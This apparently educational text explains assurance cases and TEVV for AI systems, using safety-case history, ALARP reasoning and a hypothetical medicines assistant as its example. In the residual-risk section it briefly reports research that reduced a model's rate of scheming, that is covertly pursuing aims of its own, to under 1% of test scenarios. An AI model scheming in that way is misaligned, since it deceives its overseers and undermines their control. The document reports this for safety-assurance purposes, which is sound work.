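# Assurance cases and test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for AI systems used at scale

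## What assurance cases and TEVV are

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated use. The property might be security, reliability or freedom from harm to the environment. When the property is safety, engineers call the argument a safety case, and its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Companies and armed forces have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft for decades, and some developers of advanced AI have recently taken up the idea. Most of the evidence for an assurance case comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which people use to find out what a system does and whether it meets their needs.

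### Claim, evidence and argument

*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) divides an assurance case into three elements: a claim that states a property of the system, evidence about how people designed, built and tested the system, and an argument that this evidence is enough to establish the claim. The main claim rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence or by still smaller claims. Most safety standards list only the evidence a company must produce and leave out the reasoning that persuaded the standards committee. An assurance case writes that reasoning down, often as a diagram, so that outsiders can challenge it. Even a good case strongly supports its claim but does not prove it.

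The most widely borrowed definition of a safety case, from the UK Ministry of Defence, is a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe" for one stated use in one stated setting. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* follows Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, in holding that nobody can argue for safety without reference to the context of use. A good case for flying passengers between airfields in a helicopter gives little support for landing the same helicopter on a ship at night. A claim's operating context is the users, inputs, tools and surroundings it covers, and a change in any of them reopens the question of whether the system is safe.

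The manual also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report. The report summarizes the case at one moment, such as before the first trial flights. The case is the whole body of argument and supporting material, and its owner has to keep it accurate from the first design until the system is scrapped. The owner also bears the burden of proof, because the system is not presumed safe.

### Testing, evaluation, verification and validation

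The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines evaluation broadly as any documented way of determining how far a system meets a set of criteria, including interviews with users. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which someone measures a characteristic by a fixed and repeatable procedure, such as scoring a system's answers to a set list of questions. Verification and validation are two purposes that an evaluation can have, so the four terms in TEVV are not consecutive steps. Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that it meets the needs of a particular use, which requires the evaluator to know who the users are and what they are trying to do.

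A system can pass verification and still fail validation, as a hypothetical medicines assistant shows. The assistant combines a language model (software that replies to text with text) with a drug database, and it answers 10 million questions a month from members of the public. Suppose its specification requires every dose in an answer to match the database entry for that drug, but the database holds only adult doses. Checkers compare thousands of answers with the database and find that every dose matches, so the assistant passes verification. Then a parent asks how much of a painkiller to give for a fever, meaning a child's fever, and receives the correct adult dose. Parents are a large part of the public, so the assistant fails validation. Further checks against the specification would not have exposed the fault.

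Aviation has had the same problem. Rushby reported in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, but had traced some to faulty requirements that the software implemented correctly.

TEVV produces evidence, and the assurance case explains what that evidence supports. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes the purpose of TEVV as providing evidence that systems can meet an organisation's goals while keeping negative effects small. A score on a list of dosage questions only measures performance on those questions. To use it to support a claim about patients, the operator of the medicines assistant has to argue that the questions resemble the ones people really ask, that the markers could recognise a dangerous answer, that the version on sale is the version tested, and that users understand the replies as the markers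 did. Any one of these steps can fail, and a reviewer can only object to steps that somebody has written down. Kelly's view is that an argument is unfounded without evidence, and that even a large amount of evidence is unexplained without an argument. He complained that engineers pile up evidence and leave the argument connecting it to their claims implicit, and the Military Aviation Authority repeats this complaint.

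The case also helps to decide which tests to run. If the operator lists the ways the assistant could hurt someone before testing begins, testers can check for those, and a safety problem found early may still be cheap to design out. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for equipment projects, allows for historical records, analysis and expert judgement alongside test results, and expects evidence that staff in key roles were competent.

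### From reactors to frontier models

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and the Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 made the practice part of licensing. Those early cases were narratives about a design and the reasons for it. Explicit arguments came later, Rushby writes, when engineers in the late 1970s were considering an American reactor with a computer-based shutdown system and found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. The offshore oil and gas industry adopted safety cases after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended them, and regulations made in 1992 required operators to submit one for each installation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.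 After November 1995, no installation could legally operate in British waters without an accepted case. According to Rushby, reportable offshore accidents fell by more than 75% within a decade, though it is hard to say how much of the fall was due to safety cases. In HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), nine of 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence.

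The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the manufacturer had written the aircraft's safety case without involving the people who flew and maintained it, and that 40% of the risks in it, including the fatal one, had never been properly dealt with. He called this "paper safety". He still wanted to keep safety cases, provided that the services wrote them in-house, kept them short and used them to manage risk rather than to declare safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the surge of interest in safety cases for frontier models, the most capable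 general-purpose AI models, to 2024, when the UK AI Security Institute made them a research agenda. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues doubt that frontier AI developers and researchers have borrowed enough from established safety-case practice, since much of this work justifies releasing a finished model and has little to do with the choices made while building it.

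### Machine learning components, language models and agents

A machine learning component learns its behaviour from data and works as part of a larger system. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a road-sign detector in a self-driving car. Its developers collect pictures of roads and label each sign with its position and type. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs come close to the labels, so nobody writes a rule for what a stop sign looks like. The developers hope the model will also be right about pictures that were not in the collection. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed.

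A language model is a machine learning component for text. It is trained on an enormous quantity of writing to predict how a passage continues, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can produce fluent but false statements, called hallucinations. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by a British safety consultancy for the UK nuclear regulator, holds that developers cannot in general eliminate hallucinations, so the rest of the system has to be designed to catch them.

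An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching, running programs or sending messages. It uses the result of each step to choose the next one, sometimes through a long task with nobody watching. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change every few months. The medicines assistant is a system that combines a language model with ordinary software, namely a database and a web page. As long as it only looks up drugs and replies, it can do harm only through what people read. If its operator also let it reorder prescriptions, it would be an agent, and the old safety case would no longer cover it.

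### Why learned systems strain the older practice

Safety engineers developed their methods for systems that people specify in advance, use for known purposes and change slowly. Large AI systems instead learn their behaviour from data, and each model serves many uses and is soon replaced. So many people use each model that even rare failures happen regularly.

Conventional software assurance starts from a written specification. Engineers derive a design from it and code from the design, and reviewers can check each stage against the one before. Adelard points out that this assumes a complete account of what the system should do for every input. Nobody can write one for a task such as finding the people in a photograph, and if somebody could, the task probably wouldn't need machine learning. The developers state a broad requirement and the training examples determine the rest, so the data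 serve as the specification. The data may not match what the designers intended. This is hard to check for a language model, because the training text may be unavailable to assessors or too large for them to review.

A reviewer also cannot open a trained model and point to the part that implements a requirement, so the model has to be tested from the outside. The number of possible inputs makes this hard. Paterson and colleagues count over 6 million values in a single frame of high-definition video. Outputs can also change abruptly between inputs that look alike, so correct answers on two inputs do not show that the model is correct on the inputs between them. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that testing alone could give the confidence a nuclear operator needs. Ordinary software cannot be tested exhaustively either, even at moderate size according to Rushby, but its assessors can also trace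 requirements to code. For a learned component, most of that link is missing. This may be acceptable in a tool that suggests film titles, but the stakes are higher for one that suggests doses, and its developers have to make up for the missing link somehow.

The second departure concerns who uses the model, and for how long. The Military Aviation Authority warns that it is difficult to make a single convincing claim of safety for a system with many uses. Airlines can divide the work among manufacturer, maintenance firm and operator, each with its own safety argument, because commercial flying takes place in a stable and well-understood context. A general-purpose language model has no such context, since the same model may be used in the medicines assistant, a homework tutor and a program that drafts contracts. According to NIST, the developer understands the model but is unlikely to know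 what resellers and end users do with it, while the end user knows the need but lacks the technical insight. The developer can therefore verify the model against its own requirements but cannot validate it for a worried parent. The operator of the medicines assistant is better placed to do that, but it did not build the model and cannot inspect it.

When engineers change one function in ordinary software, they test that function and rerun older tests to check that nothing else broke. A change to a learned model can alter its answers to any input, including those it used to get right, and for all but the simplest models nobody can predict which answers will change. Adelard therefore expects a change to the data or the model to require repeating all the testing, and usually the training too. A supplier's update to the medicines assistant, for example, could improve its answers on average but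 bring back an error about one drug that the operator had fixed months before. The evidence in the assurance case would still describe the previous version.

Suppose, for illustration, that the medicines assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million questions. A pharmacist with that error rate would almost certainly retire without making such an error, and a team testing the assistant by hand would very probably never see one. But at 10 million questions a month, the assistant would give about ten dangerous answers a month. If the rate were one in 100,000, it would give about a hundred. Not all of them would hurt somebody, since some readers would notice the mistake or check with a doctor, but the operator could no longer treat dangerous answers as exceptional.

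Civil aviation already assesses rare failures this way, across a whole fleet rather than for a single flight. Under the American rules that Rushby describes, a failure that could prevent safe flight and landing has to be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all airplanes of one type. Applying the same idea to an AI system is harder, partly because its use can grow very quickly after release and partly because its failures tend to repeat. Pharmacists make different mistakes, so one pharmacist's wrong belief about a drug mostly affects that pharmacist's customers. The medicines assistant answers everyone with the same model, so if it regularly confuses two drugs with similar names, everyone who asks about either is exposed to the same mistake until somebody notices and corrects it.

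## Stating the claim: the system, its use and the risk accepted

The main claim of an assurance case specifies a system, a use and a level of risk that somebody has agreed to accept. These have to be settled in roughly that order, because nobody can list a system's hazards without knowing its boundaries, or judge its risk without knowing who will run it.

### The system and its operating context

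Assessors can define the system as the technology alone, or include the staff who supervise it, the organisation they work in and earlier work such as choosing the training data. Adelard considers defining it as the AI alone too narrow, because that leaves out the people and ordinary software that have to catch the AI's mistakes. Adelard also wants whoever accepts the system to judge it against requirements for the whole system, not only by an evaluation of the AI.

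A narrow system boundary for the hypothetical medicines assistant would include only the language model. A more useful boundary also includes the drug database, the software that connects it to the model, the web page, and the staff who correct the database and read complaints. The model's supplier is outside this boundary, but the operator still depends on it and needs a contract that specifies, for example, how much notice the supplier must give before changing the model.

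A product can be safer or less safe than the model it uses. Suppose the model misstates one dose in a thousand. If an ordinary program compares each dose with the database and holds back any that differ, the product may be much safer than the model. But a model that copies every database entry exactly will also copy the wrong ones, and a badly designed page may cut off the warning at the end of a long reply. The supplier's test results therefore support a claim about the product only when the operator adds evidence about everything else inside the boundary.

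The claim also describes the operating context. The assistant's users are members of the public in the UK, some ill, tired or asking on behalf of someone else. They type in English, misspell drug names and often leave out the patient's age. The model can read the database but cannot change it, and no clinician sees a reply before the user does. A hospital that wanted the assistant on its wards would need a new claim, because almost every part of this description would change.

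Parents would still ask about their children's doses if the context said "adults only". The operator could make the assistant ask for the patient's age and refuse to continue if the patient is a child, or add children's doses to the database and widen the claim to cover them. Suppose the operator widens the claim and has the assistant ask for the patient's age before stating any dose.

### Hazards and the hazard log

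A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. In HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the safety regulator's staff, water on a staircase is a hazard because somebody could slip on it. The risk depends on how likely a fall is and how serious the injury would be. Feakins and colleagues also use "hazardous event" for an event that can cause harm, such as a person stepping on the wet stair.

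The assistant's main hazard is stating a dangerous dose as correct, because a reader may act on it. A reply that admits doubt and refers the reader to a pharmacist is only a nuisance. Adelard points out that some AI errors, such as wrong but highly plausible outputs, have no visible symptom. The operator therefore cannot count on readers to notice a wrong dose.

Adelard suggests looking for other hazards with the guidewords that engineers use in a hazard and operability study. Analysts take each flow of information in the system and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it, or something else in its place. For a dose, "more" means an overdose, "less" could mean too little of a drug that prevents seizures, and "other" could mean the entry for a drug with a similar name. Adelard would also apply guidewords to people, for instance by asking what happens when users trust the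 answers too much.

The results go into a hazard log, which an organisation uses to keep track of the hazards it has to deal with and who is working on each. Three entries from the assistant's invented log might look like this:

| Hazard | How it could arise | Measures | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous dose stated as correct | The model alters a number, confuses two drugs or misreads the patient's age | A program checks each dose against the database; the assistant asks for the age and repeats the drug's name | A dose that is correct for a different drug or patient passes the check |
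| Outdated advice | A manufacturer changes its advice and the database lags behind | Staff update the database daily | Errors lasting up to a day |
| Delay in an emergency | A user describes an overdose and waits for a reply | Ordinary software shows an emergency number when it detects certain words | The software misses unusual wording |

People disagree about which hazards belong on the list for a frontier model. Feakins and colleagues note that much of the work on safety cases for such models covers only catastrophes, which one influential framework defines as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the damage reaches that size, and who decides. A cut-off may be sensible for a team with limited time, but it is a decision about whose injuries count, and the team should state it as such in the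 case. Wrong doses hurt people one at a time, so they could easily be left off such a list, however many people they hurt in total.

### Removing, reducing and accepting risk

Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and, if they can't, reduce its likelihood or severity. The operator could eliminate most wrong doses by forbidding the model to write any dose and showing the database entry instead, but many people use the assistant because they can't make sense of such entries. Adelard describes the same difficulty in nuclear plants, where restricting an AI system to a known set of safe outputs may remove much of the reason for using it. The operator might compromise by showing only the official leaflet for drugs such as methotrexate, where a small mistake can kill. For other drugs, the checking program reduces the likelihood of harm, and a line about the signs of overdose reduces its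 severity.

The risk that remains is the residual risk. For example, Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used a training method to cut a model's rate of scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own) from over 10% to under 1%. A developer that releases the model accepts the risk from the scheming that remains. These rates are percentages of test scenarios, so estimating the risk also requires knowing how often such situations come up in real use and how much damage would follow.

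A named person has to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. HSE explains that under British health and safety law, whoever creates a risk is responsible for managing it. In the invented example, the assistant's operator is therefore responsible for the risk of wrong doses, even though another company built the model. The operator's medical director signs to accept that risk. Adelard warns against using a human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone who takes the blame for errors they had little chance of spotting. Telling readers to check every answer with a pharmacist would make the readers a liability sink if it were the only safeguard.

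### As low as reasonably practicable

She needs some basis for deciding how much risk to accept. British law mostly requires whoever creates a risk to make it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), rather than setting a numerical limit. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that the owner of a risk must weigh it against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's guide gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

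There is no formula for the cases in between, but HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis record a rule of thumb from nuclear regulation. A precaution may cost up to three times its benefit when workers are at risk. When the public is at risk, the factor is two for low risks and ten for high ones.

HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) sets limits on this weighing. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in almost all circumstances, whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, the risk is "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually ask for further action to reduce it unless a reasonably practicable measure is available. HSE calls these figures guidelines to interpret with common sense, but people often misuse them, as the consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues complain in *Risk tolerability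 targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

Suppose 2 million people each ask five questions a month, and the operator proposes a target of at most one dangerous answer per million. That target allows 10 dangerous answers a month, or 120 a year. If one dangerous answer in a hundred leads to a death, a user who asks 60 questions a year has a yearly risk of death of 0.6 in a million, which is broadly acceptable by HSE's guideline. Across all users, however, there would be 1.2 deaths a year. HSE recognises that a low average risk to each person can add up to a total that society will not accept.

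The ALARP rule therefore matters even after the assistant has met the target. Suppose a team of pharmacists costing £2 million a year could halve the number of dangerous answers, preventing 0.6 deaths a year. If the operator values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £1.2 million a year, so hiring the team would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the factor of two for low public risks, however, the operator would have to hire the team, because the cost is only about 1.7 times the benefit.

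ALARP's main strength is that it keeps up the pressure to improve and can apply to a technology that has no standards yet, but it leaves a lot to judgement. HSE's inspectors settle most cases by comparing a company's precautions with established good practice. Little such practice exists for language models that advise the public, so operators have to argue from first principles, using risks they can barely estimate. Even in the nuclear industry, which has decades of experience with ALARP, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) found that the way the rule was interpreted encouraged risk aversion and added cost and delay. HSE (2025) was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but did not intend to change the principles behind its limits.

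### Integrity levels, human performance and capability thresholds

Engineers who build electronic safety systems often express the risk reduction they need as a safety integrity level (SIL). They estimate the risk without the safety function, and the gap between that and the risk they can tolerate determines the level. The level then determines how rigorously they have to design and check the function. IEC 61508, the general international standard, has four levels. Carmakers use a similar scale from ISO 26262.

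If the assistant's model alone stated a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers, the operator would need a hundredfold reduction to reach its target, so the checking program could miss at most one in a hundred of those doses. The program is ordinary software, so its developers could follow IEC 61508, but the model's developers could not. ISO/IEC TR 5469, the technical report that extends IEC 61508 to AI, defines terms and considerations but gives no rules for achieving an integrity level, according to UKAEA (2024), the UK's fusion research body. Adelard thinks an AI component cannot at present match the reliability of conventional software. Developers can also use compliance with a standard as indirect evidence of a failure rate. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that no such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers decide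 for themselves how much assurance is enough.

Comparing the system with people is easier to explain to the public, and it gives credit for harm that the system prevents. Adelard accepts that an AI system less reliable than conventional software could be justified if it removes more risk than it adds, provided the remaining risk is tolerable and ALARP. But the result depends on which people the operator chooses for the comparison. The assistant might make more mistakes than a pharmacist but far fewer than a worried parent searching the web, which gives its operator an interest in choosing the parent. The assistant can also be better than the alternative on average but worse for a particular group. Even a fair comparison would not excuse the operator from adding a cheap safeguard, so human performance works better as a minimum than as the whole test.

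Frontier developers have set themselves a different kind of limit. Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels call for stronger safeguards once a model has certain abilities, such as seriously helping someone make a biological weapon. A developer can use such a threshold without estimating how often anyone will attempt an attack, and can prepare the safeguards in advance. Feakins and colleagues see a resemblance to SILs, but note that SILs tend to rest on industry standards while the developers' levels rest on voluntary commitments. The company that wants to release the model also chooses the threshold. A model below every threshold can still make dangerous errors, such as recommending an adult's dose for a child.

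### When the harm is a catastrophe

For the assistant, multiplying probability by severity gives a usable answer of 1.2 deaths a year. Feakins and colleagues observe that if releasing a model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. The product would then be infinite whether the chance was one in ten or one in a billion, so we could not use it to distinguish a reckless release from a careful one.

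They suggest using ALARP to solve this, since it lets a risk owner go ahead once the cost of further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This doesn't seem to work, because if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it slightly less likely, and no finite cost can be disproportionate to that. Applied strictly, the rule would block the release for as long as anyone could think of another precaution.

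Assigning a finite severity doesn't help much either. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance gives eight. Nobody has the data to tell these probabilities apart, so the expected number of deaths rests mostly on a guess about the probability.

Besides the product, HSE proposes a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once, and it holds that some consequences are too extreme to accept however unlikely they are. Under this limit, an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above once in 5,000 years. Fifty deaths every 5,000 years averages one death a century, far fewer than the assistant would cause, but HSE sets the limit there because the deaths would happen together. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance on major accident hazards,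 likewise tells inspectors to consider large numbers of people dying at once when they judge whether a precaution costs too much. Applying a limit like HSE's to frontier AI would still require a credible estimate of the probability. Without one, a developer has more to gain from arguing that its model lacks the ability to cause the catastrophe.

### Absolute and probabilistic claims

The person who accepts the risk also has to decide how to word the claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast the absolute claim that a system "does not pose any cyber-risk" with a claim that the probability of harm above X billion dollars or Y lives is at most Z%. The absolute claim is harder to support, since a single counterexample refutes it. The probabilistic claim is easier to support but harder to agree on, because somebody has to replace X, Y and Z with numbers and defend them. (How confident a reviewer should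 be in the argument is a separate matter, even when the claim contains a probability.)

Many safety cases claim that the system "poses no unacceptable risk", which falls between the two. The phrase sounds absolute but depends on a threshold that it doesn't state. A regulator who would tolerate one death a decade and a company that would tolerate one a month could both sign it, and they would discover their disagreement only after somebody had died.

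The medicines assistant's operator could not support a claim that the assistant never states a dangerous dose. The operator can gather evidence for a limit of one dangerous answer per million, although this will take millions of test questions. The medical director then has to sign a document that allows for ten dangerous answers a month, which would look terrible if a newspaper reported it. But HSE is clear that a risk can be ALARP and still lead to harm, and a vaguer claim would not reduce the number of dangerous answers.

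### Two claims and their repair

Suppose the operator's first draft reads: "The language model is safe for medical use." It describes the model instead of the product, covers every medical use from reading scans to planning surgery, and doesn't define "safe". A better version would be:

> When members of the public in the UK ask the medicines assistant questions, at most one answer in a million, counted over a month, states a dangerous dose as correct.

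The case would also state which versions of the model, database and checking program the claim covers. It would define a dangerous dose, perhaps as one high or low enough that it could seriously harm the patient described in the question.

A second draft claim, "The assistant gets children's doses right 99.9999% of the time," has three problems. A dose can be slightly wrong and do no harm, the wording leaves open whether a refusal to answer counts as right, and it is unclear which questions the percentage covers. If one question in ten is about a child's dose, one error per million of those questions means one a month, but one per million of all questions means ten. The operator could instead claim that at most one in a million of the answers the assistant gives about children's doses states a dangerous dose as correct. The case should include this as a separate claim, because the overall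 limit would still allow all ten of a month's dangerous answers to concern children.

The hazard log should record the volume of use next to the rate of dangerous answers. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, says that a system needs more assurance when thousands are in use for years than when a handful are used briefly. If use of the assistant grew tenfold, the rate the medical director accepted would mean a hundred dangerous answers a month, and the operator would have to ask her again whether she accepts the risk.

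## Writing the argument from claim to evidence

The medicines assistant's operator needs to support the claim that at most one answer in a million states a dangerous dose as correct. Such a claim is hard to check directly, so the operator breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to compare with a test report, an inspection or a record. The argument is the explanation of why the smaller claims together are enough to support the original one.

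### What a finished case contains

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. "Dose accuracy" is a topic and "test the doses thoroughly" is an instruction, so neither is a claim.

Besides claims, evidence and the reasoning that joins them, a finished case contains the context, assumptions, justifications and defeaters a reader needs to judge that reasoning. Context defines terms and sets limits, for example by listing the model versions the claim covers. An assumption is a statement the author relies on without supporting it, such as that the supplier will give notice before changing the model. A justification gives the reason for a choice, such as why the operator counts dangerous answers over a month. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them, and a good case lists the defeaters its authors considered and their answer to each.

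### Two notations

Most authors draw the case as a diagram. Engineers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), maintained by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), contains the current rules. The main alternative is a simpler notation developed by the consultancy Adelard and set out in its *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

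| Part of the case | In GSN | In CAE | Example from the medicines assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The checking program holds back any dose that differs from the database |
| Reasoning | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Argue over each way a dangerous dose could arise |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence | Test report for the checking program |
| Context | Context (rounded box) | Text attached to the claim | The users are members of the public in the UK |
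| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | Text attached to the claim | The supplier gives notice before changing the model |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | Text attached to the claim | A month is long enough to count rare errors |

GSN has two kinds of arrow. Arrows with a solid head lead from a claim to whatever supports it, and arrows with a hollow head lead to its context, assumptions or justifications. The arrows may not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath them, whereas a justification applies only to the element it is attached to. A strategy only describes a step in the argument, so an author should be able to delete every strategy without changing the logic. CAE also lets authors leave out the argument box when the reasoning is obvious to the intended readers.

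CAE suits readers who are new to assurance cases, since it has only three symbols to learn. GSN suits large cases that several organisations write together, because it has standard symbols for unfinished claims, reusable patterns and separate modules. For example, the assistant's operator could refer to a claim in a module that the model's supplier maintains. According to SCSC, the operator would then be asserting that the two modules' contexts are consistent, which would be false if the supplier had tested the model only on questions about adults. An argument can be unsound in either notation, and an indented list works just as well when there are only a few claims.

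Authors usually work downwards. They state a claim, define its terms, choose a way to support it, and repeat this for each sub-claim until they can cite evidence. If the tests already exist, they can start from the bottom and ask what each report establishes. Either way, they may find that the evidence is too weak for the claim directly above it. If the assistant's testers covered only the 500 most common drugs, for example, the operator has to run more tests or narrow that claim to those drugs, along with every higher claim that depends on it.

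### Splitting a claim without leaving gaps

When a claim is split into parts, *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires that the list of parts be complete and that the claim hold for the whole whenever it holds for every part. How hard this is to show depends on how the claim is split.

One common way to split a claim is by hazard. SCSC uses the example of a factory press, with a separate claim for each way it could trap an operator: hands in the plunger, hands in the drive machinery, or upper body in the drive machinery. The split fails if the analysts missed a hazard, so the case needs evidence that they searched well. For a language model this evidence tends to be weak, because people keep discovering new capabilities after the model's release.

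Dividing by component suits a system whose parts come from different suppliers, but parts that each work as specified can still fail together. The assistant's model might write "half a tablet" while the checking program looks only for digits, so the case also needs claims about how the components connect. The hundredfold reduction the operator needs from the program also has to hold for the mistakes this particular model makes, and a program that performed well on randomly altered digits may do much worse on those mistakes.

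A split by life-cycle stage covers data collection, training, testing, release and updates in turn. AMLAS, a University of York method for machine learning components, has an argument pattern for each of its stages. This split helps a reviewer find where the work could have gone wrong. However, careful work can still produce a bad product, and SCSC regards evidence about process as indirect support for a claim about the product. The stages must also include everything that can change the system, such as a supplier's update after the final test.

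The author can also divide a claim by operating context, for example into questions about adults and questions about children. The groups must cover every question, including those that don't say whose medicine it is. If each group's rate of dangerous answers is at most one in a million, so is the overall rate, whatever the mix of questions. If the author divides the claim by cause instead, the rates have to be added, because three causes that each produce one dangerous answer in a million could together produce three.

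### Deductive steps and the search for defeaters

When a split meets both of Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions, the step is deductive, so the claim must be true if all its sub-claims are. They observe that steps in existing cases are often inductive, meaning the sub-claims strongly support the claim but don't guarantee it. In their framework, Assurance 2.0, they ask authors to make each step deductive where possible and to acknowledge the gap where it isn't.

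For example, a claim that a test process is sound may rest on three sub-claims: the method of judging the answers is sound, the procedure is sound, and the testers used the real software. These don't guarantee the conclusion, because something else might have spoiled the tests. The case's author therefore adds a side claim that nothing else could have spoiled them, and must support it with evidence, much as an analyst must support a list of hazards. The uncertainty remains, but reviewers now have a specific statement to challenge. Early in a project, the author can mark an unfinished step with a side claim that reads "something missing here".

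Assurance 2.0 has only five kinds of step, so that authors don't have to invent their own. An author can:

- divide a claim into parts (decomposition);
- replace a vague term with a precise one (concretion);
- argue from one thing to an equivalent one, such as from the tested version to the released version (substitution);
- work out one value from others (calculation);
- rest a claim directly on evidence (evidence incorporation).

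Evidence incorporation always takes human judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, as well as if it were true. They suggest a measure by the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, in which *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

Suppose the assistant's operator claims that its markers can recognise a dangerous answer, and the evidence is that the markers agreed with pharmacists on last year's test questions. If good markers had a 90% chance of agreeing, but the questions were so easy that poor markers had an 80% chance, the measure is (0.9 − 0.8)/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.06. The evidence fits the claim well but barely supports it. If harder questions cut the poor markers' chance to 10% and left the good markers' at 90%, the measure would be 0.8. In most cases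 Bloomfield and Rushby would use "low", "medium" and "high" instead of numbers, since the benefit comes from asking whether the evidence would be less likely if the claim were false. They apply this question to the statement that a system "passed N tests", which is true of nearly any system if nobody counts the failures. The author should instead claim N successes in a row with no other failures.

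Bloomfield and Rushby say that authors should search for defeaters systematically, as they would for hazards, and record the work. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, for example when the testers used an old version of the system. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a record of a dangerous answer. The author can show that the doubt is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove it, or accept it openly as a residual doubt. In GSN, a dashed arrow marks a challenge and a cross marks anything that the challenge defeats.

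Authors who are trying to support a claim have trouble finding its weaknesses. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a different team to write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false, which needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Barrett and colleagues, who applied Assurance 2.0 to a frontier model, also want challengers from outside the company and propose a way to decide which defeaters to address first.

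SCSC is less keen on deduction. Its standard describes assurance arguments as generally inductive and warns reviewers against "chasing an unattainable deductive argument". For example, a car's speed of 80 mph suggests that the driver is breaking the speed limit but doesn't prove it, because the road may be private. Under Assurance 2.0 the author would add a side claim that the road is public, but the conclusion could still be wrong if the car were an ambulance. For a learned component this disagreement matters less than it might seem, because both approaches rely on statements that nobody can prove, such as that the test questions resemble real ones. Writing such a statement as a separate claim makes it harder to overlook but doesn't make it any truer, and reviewers may treat a step as settled because an author has written "there are no other causes".

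### A fragment for the medicines assistant

To handle a dose question, the assistant retrieves a database entry, words a reply, and decides whether to refer the user to a pharmacist instead of stating a dose. The operator could split its main claim into one claim for each of these three stages. In this invented fragment, C is a claim, E is evidence, S is a side claim and D is a defeater.

- C1: When members of the public in the UK ask the medicines assistant questions, at most ten answers in ten million, counted over a month, state a dangerous dose as correct.
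  - S1: A dangerous dose can arise only if the assistant retrieves the wrong entry, misstates the right one, or answers a question it should have referred to a pharmacist.
    - D1: The right entry can itself be out of date.
      - Answer: The operator adds a claim, C5, that outdated entries cause at most one dangerous answer in ten million, and rewrites S1 to include this cause. The evidence is the log of database updates and the number of questions about each affected drug.
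  - C2 (retrieval): At most four answers in ten million state a dangerous dose because the assistant retrieved the wrong entry for the drug or the patient.
    - E2: A comparison of the entries retrieved with those pharmacists chose for the same questions, including questions with misspelt drug names and missing ages.
  - C3 (wording): At most three answers in ten million state a dangerous dose because the reply misstates the entry.
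    - E3: An automated comparison of the doses in replies with the doses in the entries.
      - D2: The comparison covers amounts but not frequency, so "four times a day" can become "every four hours", which is six times a day.
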